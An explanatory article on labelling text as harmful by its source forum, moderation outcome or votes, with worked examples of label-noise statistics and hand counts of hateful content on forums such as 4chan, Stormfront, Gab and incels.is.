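# Labelling Text as Harmful by Its Source Forum, Moderation Outcome or Votes

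## What does it mean to use a community as a harm label?

Programs that detect toxic comments, hate speech or misinformation learn from examples, and somebody has to decide which examples are harmful. The careful method is annotation, in which people read each text and judge it against a written definition to produce a *harm label*. A cheaper method is to use a *community label*, which is based on a decision that a community has already made. The makers of the dataset record a comment as harmful, without having an annotator read it, if it comes from a forum known for hatred, a moderator removed it, or readers voted it down.

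The first training example in Hugging Face's public copy of *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* is a cheerful comment posted on a news site on 29 September 2015. It includes the line "would you want your mother to read this??" and ends "Really great idea, well done!" The dataset has about 1.8 million training comments. They come from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites and shut down in 2017, according to TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the data.

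The record for this comment includes four possible bases for a label. The dataset identifies the publisher only by a number, but if publication 2 is an ordinary news site, a label based on the source would mark the comment as harmless. Its "rating" is "rejected", and the only other possible value is "approved". If that field records the platform's moderation decision, as the two values suggest, a label based on removal would mark the comment as harmful. Nobody clicked "like" or "disagree", so there are no votes to base a label on. None of the four annotators who read the comment found it toxic.

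The record doesn't include a reason for the rejection. Civil Comments was unusual in having users judge a comment's value and civility before it reached the moderators' queue, according to Coral, a maker of commenting software. Nieman Lab adds that each commenter had to rate two random comments by other people for quality as well as civility. The comment may have been rejected because another user thought it was poor or a moderator thought it was off topic, even if neither thought it was toxic.

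### Who decided, and about what

Much of the research on community labels uses Reddit, which consists of *subreddits*, forums that users create and run. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports more than 100,000 active subreddits. Each has volunteer moderators, who write rules on top of the company's site-wide ones and can remove whatever breaks them. Many subreddits, especially large ones, rely on AutoModerator, a program that moderators set up to act on posts with certain words or patterns. Other users can vote a post up or down, which changes how visible it is.

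4chan is an image board where people post pictures and text to boards on set subjects. They post anonymously and rarely use pseudonyms, according to *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities* (2022). The site has no voting, so a researcher who wants to label a 4chan post by its community can usually use only the board.

In news, the publisher is the equivalent of the forum, and several organisations grade publishers. At NewsGuard, for example, journalists score whole outlets out of 100 on criteria such as whether they correct their errors. A researcher can then give every article its outlet's score.

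A *source label* marks a text according to the forum, board or publisher it came from. It depends on people having chosen to gather there for some purpose, and on a researcher or rating organisation later judging the place as a whole. *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest reasoning for such labels. Saleem and colleagues count as hateful the talk of any community that openly presents itself as hating some group of people, on the ground that such a community and its way of talking cannot exist without each other. Their choice of FatPeopleHate, a since-banned subreddit devoted to contempt for fat people, labelled 1,577,681 comments. They concede that some of this is probably ordinary chatter, but accept the mislabelled comments in exchange for more data. *The Bag of Communities* (2017) uses sources more loosely, scoring a post by how closely it resembles posts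 from nine communities on 4chan, Reddit, the similar site Voat and MetaFilter.

A *removal label* depends on whether moderators took a text down or left it up. Moderators remove text to keep a forum in order, not only because it is harmful. Reddit reports that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 27 that users wrote. The company says that this total includes items that were only off-topic or badly formatted, and that automated systems handled 68.6% of the removals. A removal label therefore often means that a program matched the text to a rule a moderator had written earlier.

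The program may increasingly be a language model. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Reddit's new Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Moderators choose whether Rules Hub removes suspected violations automatically or flags them for review. More than 700 communities had tested it by August 2026. Training a classifier on removal labels from these communities could mean training it on another classifier's output.

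Most removals concern a single text, and an archive usually shows them. Reddit puts "[removed]" where moderators took a comment down and "[deleted]" where its author did, and *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) uses this difference to count enforcement. But *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) reports that, according to moderators, replies are sometimes removed automatically along with the comment above them. The paper therefore excludes 1,051,623 removed replies, any of which might have broken no rule.

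Bans apply to accounts. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, studied commenters on CNN, Breitbart and the gaming site IGN, and treated a permanent ban as the mark of an antisocial user. Extending that label to everything the user wrote would be much less reliable, because people who eventually get banned also write unremarkable comments.

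A *vote label* is based on readers' votes on an individual text. Reddit votes move texts up or down but never remove them (*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, 2025). Readers can vote for any reason. Cheng and colleagues considered using down-votes as a sign of bad behaviour but decided against it, because a down-vote may express plain disagreement and any cut-off for how many down-votes make a comment antisocial would be arbitrary. Down-votes were also rare on Breitbart, at only 4% of votes.

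### Why not just read the texts?

Training on labels like these is a form of *weak supervision*. *ORCAS-I* (2022), which labels search queries this way, defines the term roughly as using noisy, limited or imprecise sources instead of careful annotation, or along with it. The practice is also common outside the study of harm. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) gives the example of photographs labelled by their hashtags. Someone who tags a photo #dog is thinking of the dog, and the photo may well also contain children whom no tag mentions. Like a moderator's decision to remove a post, the tag is a human judgment made for a purpose other than labelling training data.

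*Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) distinguishes inexact labels, which are too coarse, from inaccurate ones, which are wrong. A source label is inexact by construction, because it can describe a forum fairly without showing whether any one comment is harmful. A removal label is usually fine-grained enough, and when it misleads, the cause is more often that the moderator was judging something other than harm.

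The most obvious reason to accept the drawbacks of community labels is that they save money and time. *CoAnnotating* (2023) notes that labelling by hand at scale can be prohibitively expensive and slow. At four readings per comment, the usual number in the Civil Comments data, 1.8 million comments require more than seven million judgments. Labelling the 1.5 million comments from FatPeopleHate by their source required only one judgment, about the forum as a whole.

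Annotation can also hurt the people who do it. *Locating Risk* (2025) collects earlier findings of secondary trauma, burnout, changed beliefs and post-traumatic stress among workers who handle hateful or violent material. How common the harm is seems to depend heavily on the work and on how it is measured. In a survey for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 30.2% of annotators reported that labelling toxic text affected their well-being "much more" than similar tasks without it, and another 32.1% "a bit more". *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) found a worse effect in only 12 of 533 completed surveys, possibly because annotators could skip items and had harmless material mixed in. The gap is partly due to different counting methods, since the 2021 figures use each annotator's most negative answer and the 2022 figure counts every survey.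 Better working conditions may still reduce the harm, which weakens it as an argument for giving up annotation.

People also disagree about which text is harmful. Saleem and colleagues cite a study in which coders of different races, asked to identify racist tweets, agreed 33% of the time. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, report an agreement score of 0.29 from another study, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attribute such differences to people's age, personality and attitudes. Saleem and colleagues see this disagreement as a reason to use source labels, since membership of a hateful forum can be observed directly.

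The argument is only partly convincing, because someone still has to judge the forum, and a single judgment of the whole forum hides disagreement about individual comments without resolving it. Removal labels have the same problem. Sang and Stanton also cite a study in which two professional moderators labelled the same comments and had an agreement score of only 0.46. In a removal dataset, typically only one of them would have acted, so the other's disagreement would not have been recorded.

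Language models have weakened the cost argument for using community labels. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million news comments, more than any research group would readily pay people to label. But the model flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Model labels therefore have their own bias, while community labels at least come from people who had some stake in the conversation.

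### Counting the errors

To find out how good a community label is, someone has to read a sample and compare. Suppose that annotators read 1,000 invented comments whose removal labels are known:

| | Annotators: harmful | Annotators: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Kept | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of the collection that is harmful, here 80 in 1,000, or 8%. In the Civil Comments threads that Yue analysed, it is 7.6%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 60 of the 100 removed, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts that are flagged, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The harmless class is large and easy to classify,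 with an F1 of 0.97, so the macro-F1 is 0.82, which overstates how well the label identifies harmful text.

The two sets of labels agree on 940 comments out of 1,000, which sounds excellent until one notices that a label calling every comment harmless would agree on 920. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would arise if the two labels were unrelated but kept their totals:

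κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.08 for "harmful" plus 0.90 × 0.92 for "harmless", or 0.836. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), about 0.63. Labelling everything harmless gives a kappa of 0.

Precision depends on prevalence. If moderators remove 75% of harmful comments and about 4% of harmless ones, their precision is about 0.95 when half of the comments are harmful. When only 1% are harmful, it falls to about 0.15, and most of what the moderators remove is harmless. Saleem and colleagues ran their main tests on collections in which half the comments came from hateful forums and half came from elsewhere. This design is common and convenient, but precision from such a test will not carry over to a live site where harm is rare.

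Kappa has a weakness too, because it pools all errors and cannot show where they occur. Yue calculates how much a labeler with a kappa of 0.9, far better than most in this field, could still distort an estimate of whether toxicity rises as a reply thread gets deeper. The estimate could be anywhere from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level to a rise of 1.65. This is a serious limitation for community labels, whose errors may well be concentrated in particular forums or around particular groups of speakers.

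### Training, testing and searching

Researchers put community labels to three uses, and an error does different damage in each.

The most familiar use is as a *training label*. A classifier is trained on comments from a hateful forum marked as harmful and comments from elsewhere marked as harmless, and learns to tell them apart. An independent test on texts that annotators have read may then reveal mistakes in the training labels. A related use is to select a model's training text by the forum's reputation, without labelling it. HateBERT, for example, is a language model with extra training on more than a million posts from subreddits that Reddit banned for hate. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (November 2026) used it to mark each comment in a study of online misogyny as hate speech or not.

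When a community label is used as a *test label*, the classifier is counted as right if it agrees with that label. Saleem and colleagues used source labels for testing as well as training, and deliberately avoided hand-coding the test data. Their precision is therefore the share of flagged comments that came from the hateful forum, not the share that are hateful, although the name and formula are the same for both. Sometimes the community's decision is what a test should measure. *MoMoE* (2025), a system for assisting moderators, drew its 30 test subreddits from an older dataset of removals because it needed "ground truth removal labels". That is reasonable for a tool meant to predict what moderators would remove, but the same score would be poor evidence that the tool recognises harm.

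The most modest use of a community is to *find candidates* for annotation. Harmful text is rare, so annotators who read at random spend most of their time on harmless comments, and a forum's reputation can help them decide where to look. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility over artificial intelligence, first picked 21 subreddits with strong views on AI and four general ones, with about 930,000 posts in total. It then labelled each post's toxicity from the title and body alone, hiding the subreddit's name so that the forum's reputation could not sway the judgment. With this design, a badly chosen forum wastes annotators' time but does not put false labels in the data. The design still misses harm in forums that nobody thought to pick, and it measures prevalence only in the chosen forums, which may differ greatly from prevalence across Reddit.

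## When can the source of a text stand in for a judgment of harm?

When no annotator reads the comments from a hateful forum, the labels on those comments have to be based on the forum's reputation. Reputation can stand in for reading even when most of the labels are wrong, but only if the errors follow a particular pattern.

Let *x* be the text of a comment. Let *y* be 1 if the comment is truly harmful under some written definition and 0 if it is not, and let *s* be 1 if its community label marks it as harmful. Two rates describe how reliable the label is:

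*a* = P(*s*=1 | *y*=1), the chance that a harmful comment gets the label

*b* = P(*s*=1 | *y*=0), the chance that a harmless comment gets it

A perfect label would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A model that learns to predict the label from the text estimates P(*s*=1 | *x*). Since every comment is either harmful or harmless, this probability is a weighted average of the chance that such a text gets the label if it is harmful and the chance that it gets the label if it is harmless. The weights are the probabilities that the text is harmful and harmless, respectively.

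Now suppose that nothing in a text affects its label except whether it is harmful. All harmful comments then have the same chance *a* of getting the label, whatever their wording, and all harmless comments have the same chance *b*. Statisticians call this independence of *s* and *x* given *y*, and machine-learning researchers call the resulting errors *class-conditional noise*. The weighted average becomes

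P(*s*=1 | *x*) = *a* P(*y*=1 | *x*) + *b* [1 − P(*y*=1 | *x*)] = *b* + (*a* − *b*) P(*y*=1 | *x*)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive the same relation in other symbols. As long as *a* is larger than *b*, the score rises with the probability of harm. A model that predicts the label perfectly well therefore ranks comments in the same order as a model of harm would, although it has never seen a harm label. Its scores are wrong as probabilities of harm, but anyone who knows *a* and *b* can convert them:

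P(*y*=1 | *x*) = [P(*s*=1 | *x*) − *b*] / (*a* − *b*)

For a source label, the condition means that the forum's harmful comments must read like harmful comments elsewhere, and the same must hold for its harmless comments. The forum may differ from other places only in its proportion of harmful comments.

### A forum where a quarter of the comments are harmful

Suppose a dataset contains 50,000 comments from a hateful forum and 50,000 from a general background, such as a random sample of other forums, and that 24% of the forum comments and 1% of the background comments are harmful. For a real forum, someone would have to read a sample of the comments to get these figures.

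| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 12,000 | 38,000 | 50,000 |
| Background | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
| Total | 12,500 | 87,500 | 100,000 |

Here *a* is 12,000 / 12,500, or 0.96, and *b* is 38,000 / 87,500, or about 0.434.

A perfect harm detector flags exactly the 12,500 harmful comments. Measured against the source label, it has a precision of 96%, because 12,000 of those comments come from the forum. But its recall is only 24%, because it leaves 38,000 forum comments unflagged, and its accuracy is (12,000 + 49,500) / 100,000, or 61.5%. A perfect source detector would score 100% on all three measures, but its precision would be only 24% if it were used to find harm.

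The source model's raw scores can be misleading. Under the conversion formula, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a harm probability of (0.5 − 0.434) / (0.96 − 0.434), or 12.5%, which is the share of harmful comments in the whole collection. A comment is more likely harmful than not only if its score is above (*a* + *b*) / 2, or 0.697, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 will flag comments that are probably harmless.

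These values of *a* and *b* depend on how the researcher built the dataset as well as on the forum. If the researcher had collected 100,000 background comments instead of 50,000, *a* would fall to 0.92 and *b* to 0.28, even though people in the forum had behaved the same way.

The ranking survives even though 76% of the forum comments have the wrong label, because the shares of wrong labels on the two sides add up to less than 1 (0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77). *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows that this condition is enough, so one share can be close to 1 if the other is small enough.

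Particle physicists have used the same idea deliberately. Collisions produce sprays of particles called jets, each started by a quark or a gluon, and nobody can label the jets in real data with certainty. In *Classification without labels*, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) trained a small neural network to predict whether a jet came from a mixture with 80% quark jets or one with 20%. After 150,000 training examples, it separated quark jets from gluon jets about as well as a network trained on correct labels.

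However, they made the mixtures by shuffling simulated jets of known type, which guaranteed that quark jets looked alike in both. They warn that real mixtures may not have this property, since quark jets differ slightly between kinds of collision. Bonnet-Guerrini, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry*, extend the method to several sources and more than two classes, which in principle might let a researcher separate threats from insults using a handful of forums. They also have to assume that each class looks the same in every source, and call the problem "ill-posed" when it does not. This assumption is harder to justify for forums than for jets, because forums often exist because of their differences, while the differences between jet sources are subtle.

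### Topic, dialect and style

People join a forum because of its subject, and regulars may come to share its jokes and abbreviations. The chance of a comment having the source label then depends on more than harm, so *a* and *b* vary with the text. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general relation, which in the symbols used here is

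P(*s*=1 | *x*) = *b*(*x*) + [*a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)] P(*y*=1 | *x*)

A comment can get a high score either because it is harmful or because comments like it, even harmless ones, usually come from the forum.

Suppose that the forum in the example is devoted to contempt for fat people. Of its 50,000 comments, 40,000 mention body weight, compared with 1,000 in the background. The total numbers of harmful and harmless comments are unchanged. The third column of figures gives the share of each kind of comment that comes from the forum, which is the score an ideal source model would assign. The last column shows the result of converting that score with the overall values of *a* and *b*.

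| Kind of comment | Forum | Background | Source score | Converted to "harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about weight | 10,000 | 10 | 0.999 | 107% |
| Harmless, about weight | 30,000 | 990 | 0.968 | 102% |
| Harmful, other topic | 2,000 | 490 | 0.803 | 70% |
| Harmless, other topic | 8,000 | 48,510 | 0.142 | −56% |

Harmful comments still score higher than harmless ones on the same topic, but a harmless remark about somebody's diet now ranks above a harmful comment about anything else. The impossible percentages are a warning that the noise is not class-conditional, because under class-conditional noise no score could fall below 0.434 or rise above 0.96.

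Training pushes a model towards whatever reduces its errors on the source label. A crude program that flags every mention of weight matches that label on 89% of comments, compared with 61.5% for a perfect harm detector. Once a model has learned the topic, also learning to recognise harm would raise its accuracy on the source label only to 90.5%, so training does very little to push it towards recognising harm. About 24% of the comments that the program flags are harmful.

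Dialect and style can have the same effect. If speakers of a dialect are more common in the forum than in the background sample, harmless comments in that dialect will get high scores. Researchers can weaken the topic shortcut by taking the background from a *support community*, a forum for the people the hateful forum targets, since its members also talk about weight, but differences in style would probably remain. With removal labels, an AutoModerator rule that matches particular words causes the problem directly, because it makes harmless comments containing those words much more likely to be removed than other harmless comments.

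Some errors that depend on the text are less damaging. Menon and colleagues prove that errors preserve the ranking if they are most common for borderline texts and become rarer as cases get clearer, given a further condition on how the two error rates differ. These conditions could hold for a moderator who removes blatant abuse and overlooks subtle insults, but would not hold for one who is stricter with one dialect than with another.

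### Learning from positive and unlabelled texts

Sometimes a researcher trusts the positive labels but not the negative ones. For example, a site may have a list of comments that its staff confirmed as threats, while its other comments include threats that nobody reported. *Positive-unlabelled learning* treats the other comments as unknown instead of harmless. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives the example of social networks where users can like a product but cannot mark it as disliked.

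Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every labelled example is truly positive, so *b* is 0. They also assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of all the positives, which they call "selected completely at random". Under these assumptions, P(*s*=1 | *x*) = *a* P(*y*=1 | *x*), so dividing a model's score by *a* gives the probability of harm.

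To estimate *a*, they train a model to separate labelled from unlabelled examples and average its scores over labelled examples left out of training. If those examples leave no doubt about their class, each should score about *a*. Suppose the average is 0.2. A comment that scores 0.1 then has a 50% chance of being harmful, even though the model gives it only a 10% chance of having a label.

Elkan and Noto also propose a second method, in which each unlabelled example enters the training data twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, with weights that add up to 1. For an unlabelled comment with a score of 0.1, the positive copy would have a weight of 0.44, slightly below 50% because the missing label is weak evidence that the comment is harmless.

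Both methods were tested on protein records, with 2,453 labelled records from a specialised database and 4,906 unlabelled records from a general one. Earlier hand-checking had identified 348 of the unlabelled records as positive. The weighting method reached an F1 of 0.942 and the division method 0.931, close to the 0.947 of a model with all the correct labels. However, only 7% of the unlabelled records were positive, so treating them all as negative would have introduced few errors.

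The forum example violates the first assumption badly, because 76% of the comments labelled positive are harmless. Swapping the classes fixes most of this. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a problem with one uncontaminated class is equivalent to positive-unlabelled learning. The background comments are 99% harmless, so a researcher can treat them all as confirmed harmless and leave the forum comments unlabelled, instead of labelling them harmful because of where they appeared.

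But the second assumption now requires the background's harmless comments to be a random sample of all harmless comments, including the forum's. In the weight example they are not, because few of them are about weight. The model would therefore tend to treat the forum's 30,000 harmless comments as harmful.

According to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), the assumption that labelled positives are selected at random is popular because it turns the problem into ordinary classification. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most positive and unlabelled data has selection bias, for example because people label the more obvious positives. They find that allowing for this bias improves classifiers even when nobody fully understands how the labels arose. However, according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled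 data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either need an estimate of each positive example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise.

Whether a researcher can estimate the overall share of positives also depends on how the data were collected. Elkan and Noto distinguish drawing one sample in which some positives have labels from collecting the labelled and unlabelled examples separately, and only the single sample allows this estimate. Forum and background comments are normally collected separately, and the researcher decides how many to take from each, so the relative sizes of the two collections don't show how common harm is.

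Published comparisons can also overstate how well these methods work. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that evaluations often neglect the difference between the two ways of collecting data. It also found that many algorithms are tuned on a validation set with known negatives, which someone with only positive labels would not have.

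### Correcting the loss

When both kinds of label contain errors, a researcher who knows *a* and *b* can change how training penalises mistakes. A *loss* is the penalty for a prediction. Let L₁ be the loss for the model's prediction if the comment is harmful, and L₀ the loss if it is harmless. Ordinary training would use L₁ for every forum comment and L₀ for every background comment. Natarajan and colleagues replace them with these combinations:

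Forum comment: [(1 − *b*) L₁ − (1 − *a*) L₀] / (*a* − *b*) = 1.08 L₁ − 0.08 L₀

Background comment: [*a* L₀ − *b* L₁] / (*a* − *b*) = 1.83 L₀ − 0.83 L₁

The figures on the right are from the forum example. A background comment gets more weight than usual to compensate for the harmless comments that carry the wrong label. A harmless comment has a 43.4% chance of coming from the forum and a 56.6% chance of coming from the background. Averaging the two corrected losses with these weights cancels the L₁ terms and leaves exactly L₀. Likewise, the average for a harmful comment is L₁. Over enough data, the model therefore minimises the same loss as it would with true labels.

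Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler correction, which keeps the same loss function but weights the two kinds of mistake differently. In the example, calling a background comment harmful would get a weight of 0.697, and calling a forum comment harmless would get a weight of 0.303. This has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.697.

The theory assumes that *a* is larger than *b*, that errors depend only on the true class, and that the researcher knows both error rates. In experiments, Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by cross-validation on the noisy data and found that moderately wrong rates usually did little damage. On a standard artificial dataset, their weighted method was 90.8% accurate with clean labels and 88.5% accurate after they flipped 40% of the labels in each class. On a small set of heart-disease records, accuracy with the corrected loss fell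 from 83% with 20% of labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped. They always flipped labels at random within each class, so the experiments could not show what happens when errors depend on the text.

Blanchard and colleagues describe one way to estimate the error rates without reading any of the texts, using the highest and lowest scores a model produces. If some texts are certainly harmful and others certainly harmless, these extremes should be *a* and *b*. But in the weight example the extremes are 0.999 and 0.142, which give the harmless remark about a diet a 96% probability of harm. The method no longer produces impossible percentages, so readers lose that sign of a problem.

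Later methods mainly reduce what the researcher has to know about the labelling errors, and do less to relax the assumptions about them. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) doesn't require known error rates but still assumes that they are the same for every text of a given class. Another approach looks for losses that need no correction. Under the definition used in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), a loss is noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises it on noisy labels is as accurate on the true labels as the classifier that minimises it on clean labels. For the comments about weight, such a loss would have to tolerate wrong labels on 97% of the harmless comments.

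### Why more data does not remove the bias

Using more comments reduces random error, but it doesn't bring the source score closer to the true probability of harm. Suppose a researcher estimates the score for harmless comments about weight as the share that come from the forum. The true share is 0.968, and the estimate would typically differ from it by about 0.018 with 100 such comments and by about 0.001 with 30,990. Adding comments therefore brings the estimate closer to 0.968, although the true probability that these comments are harmful is 0.

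Even purely random labelling errors make data less useful. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derive an upper bound on a classifier's excess error that grows as the two mixtures become more alike. In the forum example, the shares of harmful comments differ by 0.23, so the bound is about 4.3 times (1 / 0.23) looser than with correct labels. A researcher can overcome this with enough comments, because the bound still shrinks towards zero as the model of the labels improves.

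Errors that depend on both the text and its class have no such remedy. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove this by constructing two different truths that produce identical labels. In a version with removal labels, moderators might have removed half of a group of comments that a model cannot tell apart. Perhaps two thirds of the comments are harmful and moderators missed a quarter of the harmful ones. Or perhaps one third are harmful, and moderators removed all of those and a quarter of the harmless ones. The model should call the group harmful in the first case and harmless in the second, but half the comments are removed in both, so more comments from the group would not help it choose.

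Im and Grigas turn this into a limit on every method that uses only noisy labels. If the two error rates for any text can add up to as much as ρ, then in the worst case the classifier's error exceeds the best possible by at least ρ/16, whatever the sample size. In both histories one error rate is a quarter and the other is zero, so ρ is 0.25 and the worst-case excess error is at least about 1.6 percentage points, and can be much greater. The limit holds even if some texts are certainly harmful and others certainly harmless. They conclude that learning requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

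### The same errors in the test set

If the test set is labelled by source in the same way as the training set, learning the bias raises a model's score. The crude weight detector scores 89% and the perfect harm detector 61.5%, so a researcher who chose between them by score would pick the wrong one. A larger test set would not correct this error and would make the researcher more confident in the choice.

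Under class-conditional noise, some comparisons remain valid. The *AUC* is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Menon and colleagues show how the AUC against noisy labels relates to the true one. For the forum example,

AUC for source = 0.23 × AUC for harm + 0.385

Two models with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would score 0.592 and 0.569 against the source label. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.023, which would be easy to miss in a small test set. The same paper presents evidence that the AUC and the average of the two classes' error rates are essentially the only measures that keep the right order when nobody knows the noise rates. F1 can get the order wrong. A perfect harm detector has an F1 of 0.38 against the source label, while a program that flags every comment gets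 0.67.

By the same equation, even a perfect harm detector has an AUC of only 0.615 against the source label, so a model that scores higher is using something besides harm. The ideal source model in the weight example reaches 0.91, which would look like success in a paper about detecting hate.

Metodiev and colleagues suggest a way to measure a classifier's true performance if the share of each class in two small samples is known. Suppose 24% of forum comments and 1% of background comments are harmful, and a classifier flags 20.6% of the forum comments and 5.65% of the background comments. If *t* is the share of harmful comments it flags and *u* the share of harmless ones, then 0.24*t* + 0.76*u* = 0.206 and 0.01*t* + 0.99*u* = 0.0565. Solving these gives *t* = 70% and *u* = 5%. The weight detector flags 80% of forum comments and 2% of background comments, so the same method gives it an impossible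 recall of 338%. A weaker link between topic and forum could produce a believable figure that is just as wrong, and the researcher would have to read some of the comments to discover the error.

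## How much of what hateful forums publish is hateful?

Some real forums resemble the invented one in the last section, where 24% of the comments are harmful. Two coders read about 2,000 random comments from each of three boards associated with the alt-right, a loose online movement built around white supremacy and opposition to immigration. The boards were r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, and the politics boards of 4chan and 8chan, both called /pol/. 8chan was a similar image board, where the gunmen who attacked mosques in Christchurch and a synagogue near San Diego in 2019 posted manifestos.

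The coders marked a comment as hateful if it expressed hatred or contempt for people because of their race, religion, sexual orientation or another group characteristic. Insults and threats of violence counted as explicit hate. Implicit hate covered negative stereotypes, falsehoods and conspiracy theories about a group, claims that one's own group is superior, and support for ideologies such as Nazism. Of the 5,981 comments that were not spam, 24.0% were hateful. The share was 13.8% on r/The_Donald, 24.0% on 4chan and 34.4% on 8chan, with a margin of error of about two percentage points for each board.

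Even on 8chan's politics board, labelling every comment as hateful would be wrong for about two comments in three. If FatPeopleHate had the same share of hateful comments, about a million of the comments that Saleem and colleagues took from it were mislabelled. However, a forum devoted to contempt for a single group might well have a higher share than a politics board.

Hand counts found lower shares of hateful content on two other sites popular with the far right. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) sampled posts from Stormfront, the largest online community of white nationalists, and split them into sentences. Of 9,916 sentences, 11.29% were hateful on their own and another 1.69% were hateful only in combination with other sentences in the same post. Three of the researchers labelled one batch independently, and their agreement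 averaged a kappa of 0.63.

Gab is a social network that attracts alt-right users, conspiracy theorists and trolls. For *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022), at least three annotators read each of 27,665 posts. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) describes the corpus as a random sample and counts a post as hateful if it degrades people or calls for violence. By that rule, 8.3% of training posts (2,027 of 24,353) and 23.5% of test posts (372 of 1,586) were hateful. The test rate is higher because the researchers balanced the test set across targeted groups. The combined rate is 9.2%, which is probably closer to the rate on Gab than either set's rate.

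### What counts as hateful

Estimates of how much of incels.is is hateful differ about twentyfold between two definitions. The site is the largest forum for "involuntary celibates", or incels, men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners and whose forums are known for misogyny. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) looked only for violence, defined as the threat or use of physical force with a high likelihood of harm. Three coders read each post, and a majority found violence in 73 of 9,936 posts (0.73%). The figure was 1.56% on Parler, a right-wing site similar to Twitter.

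*Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Grinberg and colleagues, 2024) found "violent speech" in 15.7% of a random sample of 33,028 posts from the same incel forum. Its definition was much broader and included insults to a group, implied hostility and violent language that writers directed at themselves. Two people coded 3,028 of the posts, and GPT-4 labelled the other 30,000. GPT-4's kappa with the two coders was 0.54 and 0.62, compared with 0.65 between the coders, so using a model explains little of the gap. The definition explains much more. Chen and colleagues give the example of a post that uses a racial slur and boasts of a theft, which they did not count because it involved no physical force.

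When harm is this rare, the result also depends on how researchers settle disagreements between coders. Chen and colleagues labelled 243 of the 30,000 posts in their study, which also covered political subreddits, as violent, but the coders disagreed about 676. If one coder's vote had been enough to label a post violent, at least 676 posts would have been.

The Stormfront definition is also fairly narrow. A sentence counted as hateful only if it deliberately attacked a group of people because of some aspect of the group's identity. A sentence about hating a particular black comedian did not count, although de Gibert and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that his skin colour was the reason. Phrases such as "white power" and "pro white" praise the speaker's own group without attacking another, so they were among the phrases most typical of sentences labelled not hateful. The coders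 who labelled the alt-right boards did count such praise. They found it in 5.1% of comments, and support for Nazi or white-supremacist ideas in 6.2%. Their broader definition probably accounts for part of the difference between those boards and Stormfront.

Other definitions also cover abuse unrelated to race, religion or gender. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, present the Contextual Abuse Dataset, drawn from 16 subreddits they expected to contain a lot of abuse. Two trained annotators read each entry independently, then settled disagreements in discussions led by an expert. Abuse of identity groups made up 9.9% of the labels, abuse of people for a chosen affiliation such as a political party 5.0%, and abuse of individuals 4.0%. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) merges the three categories and finds that 18.4% of 23,417 entries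 are abusive. A researcher who counts only abuse of identity groups could therefore find about half as much harmful text in the same subreddits.

### Which texts the coders read

Researchers who want many hateful examples often search for them first, so the share of hate in their sample can't be used to estimate the share in the whole forum. For *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) started with ten subreddits from a magazine's list of toxic communities and all Gab posts from October 2018. They kept only conversations containing at least one word from a list of hate terms. Three crowd workers then checked each conversation for hate speech, which Facebook's definition describes as a direct attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion or sex.

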